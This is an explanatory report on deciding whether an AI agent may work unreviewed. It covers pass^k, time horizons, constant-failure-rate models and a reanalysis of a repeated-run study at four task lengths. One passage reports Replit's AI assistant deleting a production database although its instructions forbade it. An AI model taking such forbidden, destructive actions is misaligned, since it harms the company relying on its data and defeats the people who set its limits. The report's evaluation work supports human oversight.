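# Deciding whether an AI agent is ready to work unsupervised, from repeated runs at the workflow's real length

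## The decision and the quantities behind it

An organisation that wants to hand recurring work to an AI agent must decide whether the agent may carry out a particular workflow with nobody checking each result. An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a job over many turns, calling a tool such as a database query, reading the response and choosing the next action. A *workflow* is a recurring piece of work with a defined start, finish and correct result. For example, reconciling a supplier's account starts from the supplier's statement and the company's own ledger, and finishes when every difference between them has an explanation or a correcting entry. The answer can be yes, no, or yes within limits, such as small suppliers only or every step before payment, and the evidence for it comes from test runs.

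Most of the difficulty comes from having nobody check the agent's work. Suppose an agent gets nine reconciliations in ten right. If an accountant reads each one before posting it, the mistakes take up reading time and require some rework. Without the accountant, one account in ten goes into the books wrong, with nothing to distinguish it from the other nine. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. They point to coding assistants, which programmers adopted widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reads the code before it takes effect.

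A good record under review overstates how well the agent would work unsupervised, because it includes the reviewer's corrections. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes reduces a 10% error rate to 2%. The reviewer's log of corrections is better evidence because it shows what the agent got wrong before anyone stepped in.

### The system under test

The language model is only one part of the agent. In its developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic calls the software around the model the "agent harness". The harness processes inputs, handles the model's tool calls and returns results. Anthropic treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the harness and the model together.

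Scores on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical command-line tasks for agents, give an idea of how much the harness matters. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers, so it had nearly a third more failures in Terminus 2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, but this smaller gap may be chance, since the published margins are 2.0 and 2.3 points.

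Instructions and permissions are also part of the system, and permissions largely determine how much damage a failure can do. Rabanser and colleagues cite the case of Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a production database although its instructions forbade it. If the assistant had lacked permission to delete the database, the same attempt would have failed. So the test has to use the same model version, harness, tools, instructions and permissions that will go into service. If the company later replaces the model with its successor, or grants write access that the agent didn't have during the test, the earlier results apply to a different system.

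### What a short test leaves out

Engineers have a settled meaning for reliability. Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions. The interval can be measured in hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the unit is clear. SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, treats reliability as a probability and lists what must be specified for it to be meaningful: the function, the operating conditions, what counts as a failure, and the time scale.

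Suppose an agent correctly reconciles one account with a dozen invoices, a ten-minute job for a clerk. The test had a function and a definition of failure, and it had the right conditions if the team copied the live system faithfully. But it did not cover the period, which includes both the length of one full piece of work and the number of pieces in a row. Each live account contains several hundred invoices and takes a clerk an hour and a half, and the agent will reconcile forty accounts a week. One success also can't establish a probability, since an agent that fails half the time passes a single test half the time.

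Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the classical definition transfers to agents. An agent may reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. It may encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance, so there is no fixed distribution of demands over which to compute a failure rate. The software and data around it also change over time. These objections seem right for a general assistant but weaker for a single workflow, which has a defined correct result and a fairly well-known stream of cases. Even there, suppliers change their statement formats and ledger software gets updates, so any reliability figure eventually goes out of date.

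### One success, or all of them

A *case* is one instance of the workflow with its own inputs, such as one supplier's account for March. A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one case, from start to finish. A *repeat* is a further run of the same case from the same starting state. Many developers, including Anthropic, call a case a "task" and a run a "trial". Repeats can end differently partly because language models generate text with some randomness, but there are other causes too. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero wherever they could and ran every case five times. They still found low consistency across all 15 models they tested.

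The *success rate*, or pass@1, is the probability that a single run succeeds. Call it *p*. Two quite different quantities follow from it when an agent makes *k* runs of a case. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of the runs succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that every one of them does. If the runs are independent of one another,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

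If an agent succeeds on 90% of runs, the chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost exactly 100%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.9^8, or 43%.

| Success rate of a single run | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed | All 40 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 99.998% | 10% | 0.001% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 43% | 1.5% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 92% | 67% |
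| 99.9% | almost 100% | 99% | 96% |

Pass@k is a sensible measure when something can identify the correct attempt, as a test suite can with code. An agent that posts eight reconciliations of one account, seven of them wrong, does not help a company that cannot tell which one is right. Unreviewed work should be judged by whether all of it is correct.

In use, *k* is the number of runs that must all succeed before a person next checks the work, so it depends on the staff rota. If the accountant checks every Friday and the agent handles forty accounts a week, *k* is 40, and an agent that is right 99% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of a clean week. For a 90% chance, it needs a success rate of about 99.74%, or one failure in 380 accounts. The tester does not have to run each case forty times, because the number of repeats in a test affects how well the test measures the agent and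 can be chosen based on cost and the precision needed.

Strictly, pass^k applies to *k* runs of the *same* case, whereas the forty accounts in a working week are all different. For a batch of different cases, *p* in the formula is the average success rate over the kind of cases that will arrive, and the formula assumes that they fail independently. A shared fault, such as a changed export format, breaks that assumption. Many failures then fall in the same week, so weeks with no failures are somewhat more common than the formula predicts.

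### Where pass^k came from

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the company Sierra, introduced pass^k and a test of customer-service agents. A second language model plays the customer. The agent has database tools, a written policy to follow and at most thirty actions. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the state that the test's designers marked as correct. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail cases. Its pass^8, the share of cases in which all eight runs succeed, was just under 25%.

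Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from a limited number of repeats by counting combinations. If a case had *n* repeats and *c* succeeded, the estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* repeats that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The benchmark score is the average over cases. With six successes in eight repeats, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Only one pair contains no success, so pass@2 is 96%. The method requires *k* to be no larger than *n*, so eight repeats give no direct estimate for a week of forty runs.

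If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every retail case, it would succeed eight times in a row about 2% of the time (0.612^8). The 25% is much higher, which means that GPT-4o succeeded nearly always on some cases and nearly never on others. A shop whose next eight customers bring different requests, drawn at random from such cases, would still have only about a 2% chance of serving all eight correctly.

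Because of this spread between cases, testers also report *consistency*, the extent to which repeats of the same case end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues score each case as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of its repeats that succeeded. With five repeats, a case scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. On a corrected set of τ-bench's airline cases, Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists one agent with 80.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65, another with 78.5% and 0.50, and a third with 59.2% and 0.65. A team can use consistency to tell whether failures are concentrated in identifiable cases, which it can then exclude or fix. High consistency alone doesn't show that an agent is ready, because a case that fails every time also counts as consistent.

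Newer models score higher than GPT-4o. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, frontier models in 2026 routinely exceed 80% on single runs in the retail, airline and telecom domains. Sierra gives no all-runs figure for those domains, and an 80% success rate is compatible with a pass^8 anywhere from 17%, if all cases are equally hard, to 80%, if the agent always passes some cases and always fails the rest. Where both figures exist, the all-runs rate is still lower than the single-run rate. On Sierra's harder banking domain, where the agent must find the rules in 698 documents, GPT-5.5 passes 37.4% of cases on one run and 20.6% on all four. CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, for in-car assistants, lists GPT-5.2 at 68% on one run and 53% on all three, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 67% and 58%. GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead on single runs but is the weaker of the two for unreviewed work, because it passes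 fewer cases on all three runs.

Models have even more room to improve on office work. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet tasks with five attempts at each, covers models current in September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score, 38.3%, and the median of the 20 configurations is 19.3%.

Errors in the tests affect all these scores. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original τ-bench airline cases, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. The notation also causes confusion. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives GPT-4o's 25% as "pass@8". This must be a mistake, because pass@8 is the chance of at least one success in eight runs, which can't be lower than the chance of success in one.

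### Three ways to measure length

Pass^k accounts for repetition but not for the length of a single task. Khanal and colleagues describe τ-bench's cases as ones that a person might complete in minutes. To match a test to a real workflow, a tester first needs a unit for measuring length, and there are three candidates.

*Human time* is how long a skilled person needs for the case. A *step* is one action by the agent, usually one tool call. *Wall-clock time* is how long the agent takes, including waiting. These three measures can differ widely. An account that takes a clerk ninety minutes might take an agent sixty steps and eight minutes, or sixty steps and a whole night if the agent has to wait for a supplier's reply. Sierra's banking cases need 9.5 tool calls on average and as many as 33. *τ²-Bench Airline* is the company OpenRouter's own comparison of models. The fastest model in it, Claude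 Sonnet 5.5, averages 71 seconds of wall-clock time on the airline cases. Agents that loop or stall take longer.

Human time depends on the work and not on the agent, so a manager can estimate it before any agent has run, and it does not change when the model does. The number of steps depends on the agent's route through the case, and wall-clock time depends on that route as well as on servers and other people. Human time is still an imperfect guide to how difficult a case is for a machine. Khanal and colleagues record the expected number of tool calls separately from human time because the two diverged across kinds of work in their pilot study. To compare results across lengths, they sort cases into *duration tiers*, which are bands of human time, such as 30 to 120 minutes. A tester runs and reports the cases in each tier together.

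### Four choices for the test designer

The designer of a test has to choose how long the runs should be. Running the real workflow from start to finish is the obvious choice, but also the most expensive. The designer also has to choose how to score a run. This includes deciding whether a reconciliation with one wrong entry among three hundred fails outright, and whether a correct ledger counts if the agent emailed the wrong supplier along the way.

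The next choice is the number of runs. An agent with a true success rate of 90% will succeed in ten runs out of ten more than a third of the time. The decision should therefore rest on the lower confidence bound, which is the lowest success rate compatible with the results at a stated confidence, rather than on the raw score. The last choice is the pass mark, or *required reliability*, which is the success rate that the results must show the agent exceeds before it may work without review. These choices share one budget, since longer runs cost more each and a pass mark of 99.74% requires far more runs than one of 90%.

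## How success falls as a workflow gets longer

A ninety-minute reconciliation gives an agent more chances to go wrong than a ten-minute one. The simplest way to estimate how much more often it will fail is to assume a constant risk. In every minute of human time, the agent is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the result, whatever has happened so far. If *q* is the chance of getting through one minute safely, the chance of getting through *t* minutes is *q*^*t*. A *time horizon* is the human time of tasks that an agent completes at a stated rate. Let *H* be the 50% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Then *q*^*H* = 1/2, and the success rate at length *t* is

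S(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*).

Doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that gets 90% of half-hour accounts right will get 81% of one-hour accounts and 66% of two-hour accounts right. Solving the formula for *t* gives *H* × log₂(1/*p*), the length at which the agent's success rate falls to a chosen value *p*.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of *H* | Horizon if *H* is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
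| 50% | 1 | 12 h |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 h 52 min |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 h 49 min |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 min |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 min |

So an agent that completes twelve-hour tasks half the time can complete only tasks of about ten minutes with 99% reliability. In the earlier example of forty accounts a week, the agent needed a success rate of about 99.74% per account for a 90% chance of a clean week. If each account takes a clerk ninety minutes, then by the formula the agent needs a 50% horizon of about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

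An agent that takes sixty steps, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, finishes correctly 55% of the time. To finish correctly 99% of the time, it can make only one mistake that ruins the run in about 6,000 steps.

### Ord's half-life argument

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed the constant failure rate to explain results from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on tasks with known human completion times. He calls *H* the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. An atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, and on this model an agent ten hours into a task is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has just begun.

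Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. The subtasks can differ in length, as long as a one-hour task is as risky as any series of shorter tasks that add up to an hour, such as six ten-minute tasks. This also explains why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't complete a sixteen-hour task simply by doing two eight-hour tasks in a row. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through two.

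Ord found that exponential curves, which assume a constant failure rate, matched METR's data about as well as METR's own curves, even though METR's have one more adjustable number. He took this as indirect evidence that agents of the time recovered poorly from their mistakes. People in the same data did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate allows. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier errors. But the human curve also mixes stronger and weaker people, and Ord notes that such a mixture flattens a curve even if each person has a constant failure rate. He claimed only that a constant failure rate was roughly true on these tasks, and he asked for a formal statistical comparison.

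### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's human time. They estimated the time for 21 tasks without such attempts. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored each run as a success or failure.

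METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

S(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^β).

This is the S-shaped logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of human time. β sets how steeply success falls. METR estimates it separately for each agent, so the 80% horizon can be a different share of the 50% horizon for different agents. Under a constant rate, that share is the same for every agent. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1, and a smaller share if β is lower.

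Both horizons are measured in the time the work takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists its current results, warns against reading the horizons as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### The constant rate against METR's figures

If the failure rate were constant, METR's 80% horizons would be about a third of its 50% horizons, but they are shorter than that. In the table, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures come from Ord. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5. The other figures come from METR's chart, with Claude Opus 4.5 measured on the older set of tasks.

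| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant rate | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

Ord judged the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error. The prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 is too long by a factor of more than three. METR has only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon, so the true gap may be larger than the table shows. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, still shorter than predicted.

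Differences in difficulty between tasks can produce such a gap even if the failure rate is constant within every task. Suppose that 40% of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes for the agent, and 60% are easy, with a half-life of 18 hours. At 27 minutes the agent succeeds on 54% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones, an average of 80%. At 4 hours 49 minutes it fails nearly all the hard tasks but still succeeds on 83% of the easy ones, an average of 50%. These averages match Claude Opus 4.5's success rates at the two lengths. The hard tasks lower the average early, and the easy ones then keep it well above what a single constant failure rate would give at longer lengths.

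The proportions are invented, but METR's data contain this kind of spread. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on agents doing the company's own research, allows a similar check outside METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October agents succeeded on 46% of tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of tasks needing four to eight. If agents failed at a constant rate, their success on tasks twice as long would be 0.46², or 21%. In March the two estimates were 23% and 13%, and a constant rate would have given 5% for the longer tasks.

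A curve that flattens like this doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes how Fergus Hamilton fitted METR's data early in 2026 with a curve that allows the failure rate to rise or fall with length. Hamilton found a falling rate, and Ord then dropped the assumption of a constant rate. Zhao proves that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, a mixture of tasks with different constant rates can produce exactly the same METR curve. So can a mixture in which the failure rate rises during every task.

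Repeats of the same task are more informative. If a task has a constant failure rate, two runs both succeed with probability 2^(−2*t*/*H*), the same as the chance of one success on a task twice as long. This remains true after averaging over tasks with different rates, so requiring four successes out of four should cut the 50% horizon to a quarter. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which the horizon fell by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Under Zhao's model, this smaller drop means that success on a given kind of task falls more steeply with length than a constant failure rate would imply.

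Zhao's own estimates for the five strongest models on METR's older set of tasks also indicate a rising rate. The evidence is weaker on the newer set, where none of the ten strongest models showed the effect clearly when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that runs fail independently and that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, and neither assumption can be checked with the data. Even if the result holds, the cause could be either that agents become more likely to fail as a run goes on or that longer tasks are harder for them than the extra human time suggests.

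### What changes the failure rate during a run

Recovering from mistakes can greatly lengthen an agent's half-life. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake once per hour of human time on average. If it never repairs one, its half-life is about 42 minutes. If it finds and repairs nine in ten before finishing, its half-life is about seven hours. As long as the chance of repair stays the same throughout, recovery lowers the failure rate without changing the shape of the curve.

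Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and saw recovery improve in a later model. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, an early GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1, a later OpenAI model, did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. Still, an agent can get better at one part of recovery without getting better at every part.

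Some errors become harder to repair the longer they go uncorrected. Suppose an agent matches a payment to the wrong invoice early in a reconciliation. The remaining balance is now wrong, so the agent looks for a difference that does not exist and may post an entry to explain it. Fifty invoices later, correcting the match also means undoing everything that relied on it. A longer reconciliation gives such errors more time to spread, so the failure rate can rise with length even if the agent makes new mistakes at a constant rate.

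The agent's *context*, the text the model reads before choosing each action, also fills up during a run. It contains the instructions, earlier tool responses and the agent's earlier mistakes. The harness may have to shorten or drop older parts to make room. Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake rises evenly from 0.1% at the first step to 1% at step 300. A test that stops after 30 steps would show a 96% success rate. If the failure rate stayed constant, that result would imply 65% success over 300 steps, but the actual success rate would be 19%.

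Steps also differ in difficulty. If the hardest part of a reconciliation is reading the supplier's statement at the start, reconciling three hundred invoices may be only slightly riskier than reconciling thirty. If the hardest part is a currency adjustment needed only in larger accounts, the success rate will drop suddenly at the length where that adjustment first appears.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of the same kinds of task over 10,664 runs. For each pairing of a model with a kind of task, it tested whether a constant failure rate, a straight-line decline, or a collapse beyond a threshold length best described the results. The constant failure rate fitted best in 28 of 36 pairings. In the rest, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. The steepness of the decline depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

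These results make a constant failure rate a reasonable first guess for a single kind of work, but they do not establish that it is exact. Only one of the shapes, the straight line, had a gradually rising failure rate, and none had a gradually falling one. The tasks also came from a generator, not a business. Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than a constant rate predicts. The next section describes their experiment.

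An experiment of this kind can separate the causes only if it also controls which errors occur. Zhao proposes running the first part of a task, a longer part, and the whole task several times each, and inserting errors on purpose. A team could do the same with a reconciliation by planting a wrong match in the ledger at invoice 20 and recording how often the agent finds it.

### Why a time horizon cannot approve a workflow

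An average success rate over many tasks may not match the rate for any one kind of task. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent succeeds on 62% of all ninety-minute tasks, but on 94% of the easy kind and 12.5% of the hard kind. Similarly, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A manager who knew only the average would approve some of this work too readily and reject some of it without good reason.

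METR's task times are not directly comparable to a company's own, because METR times people who are new to the task, while a company usually times employees who know it well. On a small set of METR's internal software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software, and that the contractors' times better predicted the agents' success. A reconciliation that takes the regular clerk ninety minutes might correspond to a task of many hours on METR's scale. Agents also did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

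Naam estimates from company data that agents succeed on 80% of internal tasks that are only about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so it depends partly on his judgement.

Difficulty also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises with the logarithm of human time. A team that tested only five-minute and twenty-five-minute cases could see almost no decline in success and wrongly expect none at two hours.

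Unreviewed work usually needs a success rate far above the 50% and 80% at which METR reports horizons. Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure even a 95% horizon. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extrapolating from the published figures can't replace measurement, because the answer depends on the curve assumed. The type of curve METR uses, drawn through Claude Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds. The invented mixture of easy and hard tasks fits the same two points but gives about one minute.

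Horizon estimates are also weak for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a constant failure rate, that interval corresponds to a 99% horizon between 5 minutes and nearly an hour. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

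The choice of analysis affects horizon estimates more as models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in its fitting lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. For GPT-5, METR's figures put the 80% horizon at 18% of the 50% horizon, while Zhao's fit to METR's data implies 29%.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The human times for these tasks are estimates. More long tasks should make high horizons less uncertain, but they don't measure how well an agent handles a particular company's ledger.

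Under the constant-rate formula, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 103 hours to succeed on a ninety-minute account 99% of the time. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on its January set of tasks unreliable, so that set could not have shown that an agent was good enough for the account.

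## What repeated runs at four lengths showed

The most direct way to learn how an agent's success changes with task length is to run it several times on tasks that take people different amounts of time. Khanal and colleagues did this in March 2026 with 396 tasks and ten models. They found that success fell much further in some kinds of work than in others as tasks got longer, and that results on five-minute tasks could be a poor guide to results on two-hour ones. Some of their other conclusions don't hold up when recalculated from their own figures, including the claim that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent.

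### The experiment

The tasks fall into four tiers by the estimated time a person would take: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 to 120 minutes) and very long (120 minutes or more). Each tier has 99 tasks, 33 each from software engineering, web research and document processing.

In one short software task, the agent fixes a single list-slicing mistake in a Python file. In a medium one, it rewrites database code that runs a separate query for each order's items. In a long one, it adds login checks to four unprotected parts of a web application. The longer tasks need different skills, so a fall in success between tiers can come from harder content as well as extra length.

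All ten models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They range from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. Each model worked in two harnesses. One ran a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls. The other added a scratchpad, where the model could save notes that the harness put into every later prompt. Programs scored the runs.

Khanal and colleagues planned 23,760 runs, with three repeats of each task, and their results include 23,392 of them. They put the total cost at $80 to $120, or about half a cent per run.

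### The four measures

The *reliability decay curve* plots success against the duration tiers. Khanal and colleagues define it with pass^k, but their published curves show pass@1. MiniMax M2.5 did best in the very long tier, succeeding on 83% of single runs. Its pass^3 there could be anywhere from 57% to 83%, depending on how unevenly its failures are spread across the tasks.

The *graceful degradation score* gives partial credit, from 0 to 1, for the subtasks an agent completes, so a run that stops just before the end scores higher than one that never gets started. An agent can have a respectable score and still leave most jobs unfinished. On long tasks, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.55 but completed only 39% of runs.

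The *variance amplification factor* is the variance of success in the two longer tiers divided by the variance in the two shorter ones. A value above 1 means results vary more in the longer tiers.

The *meltdown onset point* is meant to detect behavioural collapse, when an agent stops making progress and acts erratically. It uses entropy to measure how varied the agent's tool calls are within a window of five. Entropy is zero if all five calls are of the same kind and 2.32 bits if all five are of different kinds. Khanal and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 1.711 bits, based on 1,590 short runs.

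### Success by tier and by kind of work

The table gives mean success over the ten models in the plain loop, and the partial credit for each kind of work.

| | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
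| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The mean success rate drops by about 26 percentage points over the first three tiers and then stops falling. No single model follows this pattern closely. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 all succeed on 93% or 94% of short tasks and 80% to 83% of very long ones. Mistral Nemo drops from 53.5% on short tasks to 12.1% on medium ones and does not recover on longer ones.

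The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. Partial credit on software tasks halves between the shortest and longest tiers, while on document processing tasks it barely changes. One reason is that a document task that takes a person an hour can take an agent only a few tool calls.

Individual models differ even more. On the two longest tiers combined, Llama 3.3 70B succeeds on 68% of web research runs but only 12% of software runs. GLM-4.5 Air does better in software, at 77%, than in web research, at 50%. The three strongest models vary less between domains, at 75% to 82% in software and 84% to 94% in documents.

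Princeton University reports a related pattern from repeated-run tests of agents. Across models released over 24 months, reliability improved moderately in highly structured environments and hardly at all on open-ended tasks.

### Rank changes between tiers

Khanal and colleagues emphasize that some models change rank as tasks get longer. Their main example is GLM-4.5 Air, which ranks first in the short tier with 94.9% and fourth in the very long tier with 66.7%. But on short tasks it leads Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which both have 93.9%, by only one task out of 99.

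GLM-4.5 Air's lead on short tasks also depends on which of two published sets of figures is used. It ranks first in the set with margins of error. In the set printed next to the partial-credit scores, its result is 91% and it ranks fourth, as it does on very long tasks. Every percentage in the first set is a whole number out of 99, and the margins fit a sample of 99, so that set appears to count one result per task. The second set matches totals over all three repeats. If it is the fuller set, GLM-4.5 Air's rank did not change.

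GLM-4.5 Air fell further than its rivals in both sets, to between 67% and 69% on very long tasks, while the other three leaders stayed at about 80% or above. Most of that drop came from web research, since GLM-4.5 Air kept up with the leaders in software and documents.

Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B are a better example. On short tasks they are practically level, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but on very long tasks Qwen3 30B succeeds 34.3% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 54.5%. That gap of about 20 points is well outside the margins of error, and the second set of figures shows a gap of the same size. A buyer who tested both models on five-minute tasks would have had no reason to expect this difference. Khanal and colleagues also describe Llama 3.3 70B as climbing from fifth or sixth place to third or fourth, but by their own percentages it moves from seventh to sixth.

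Rankings from only a few tasks per tier are very unreliable. Khanal and colleagues tested their harness on 19 tasks before the main study, and DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 40% of the long tasks and 100% of the very long ones. In the main study, with 99 tasks in each tier, it succeeded on 85% of the long tasks and 80% of the very long ones.

### Does success fall faster than independent errors predict?

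If a model fails at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares its success rate. Khanal and colleagues use this as a baseline, assuming that medium tasks are twice as long as short ones and long tasks four times as long. They report that success falls faster than the baseline for most models. Their examples, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium tasks, are among the largest shortfalls in their data.

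The next table applies the same baseline to all ten models, using the set of figures with margins of error.

| Model | Short, observed | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 86.3% | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 96.0% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 77.7% | 81.8% |
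| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 90.1% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 65.3% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.3% | 52.5% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 55.8% | 44.4% | 31.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 57.5% | 47.5% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 8.2% | 12.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Mean | 76.3% | 62.1% | 59.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

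On medium tasks, six models score below the baseline, two of them by less than two points. On long tasks, only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B do, GLM-4.5 Air by just over two points. In the figures that appear to cover all three repeats, GLM-4.5 Air is above the baseline on long tasks and Qwen3 32B is just below it, so only Qwen3 30B is below it in both sets. On average, the models score about two points below the baseline on medium tasks and about five points above it on long ones.

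The baseline also depends heavily on the assumed lengths. Factors of two and four roughly match the tool-call counts in the study's software examples, but not human time, which Khanal and colleagues use to define the tiers. Every long task takes a person at least 30 minutes and every short task at most 5, so the factor in human time is at least six. Raising short-tier success to the sixth power predicts an average of 36% on long tasks, and all ten models beat that prediction. Mean success then stays flat between the long and very long tiers, whereas any constant risk of failure per minute would have made it fall again.

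Khanal and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to a positive correlation between errors, because an agent that has made one mistake tends to persist in it, but positive correlation makes it more likely that every step succeeds. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when failures are independent and 90% of the time when the steps always fail together. The derivation in the study's appendix has the sign reversed. For success to fall faster than the baseline, each step must be more likely to fail in a longer task than in a shorter one. That could happen if small early mistakes, harmless in themselves, made later steps harder.

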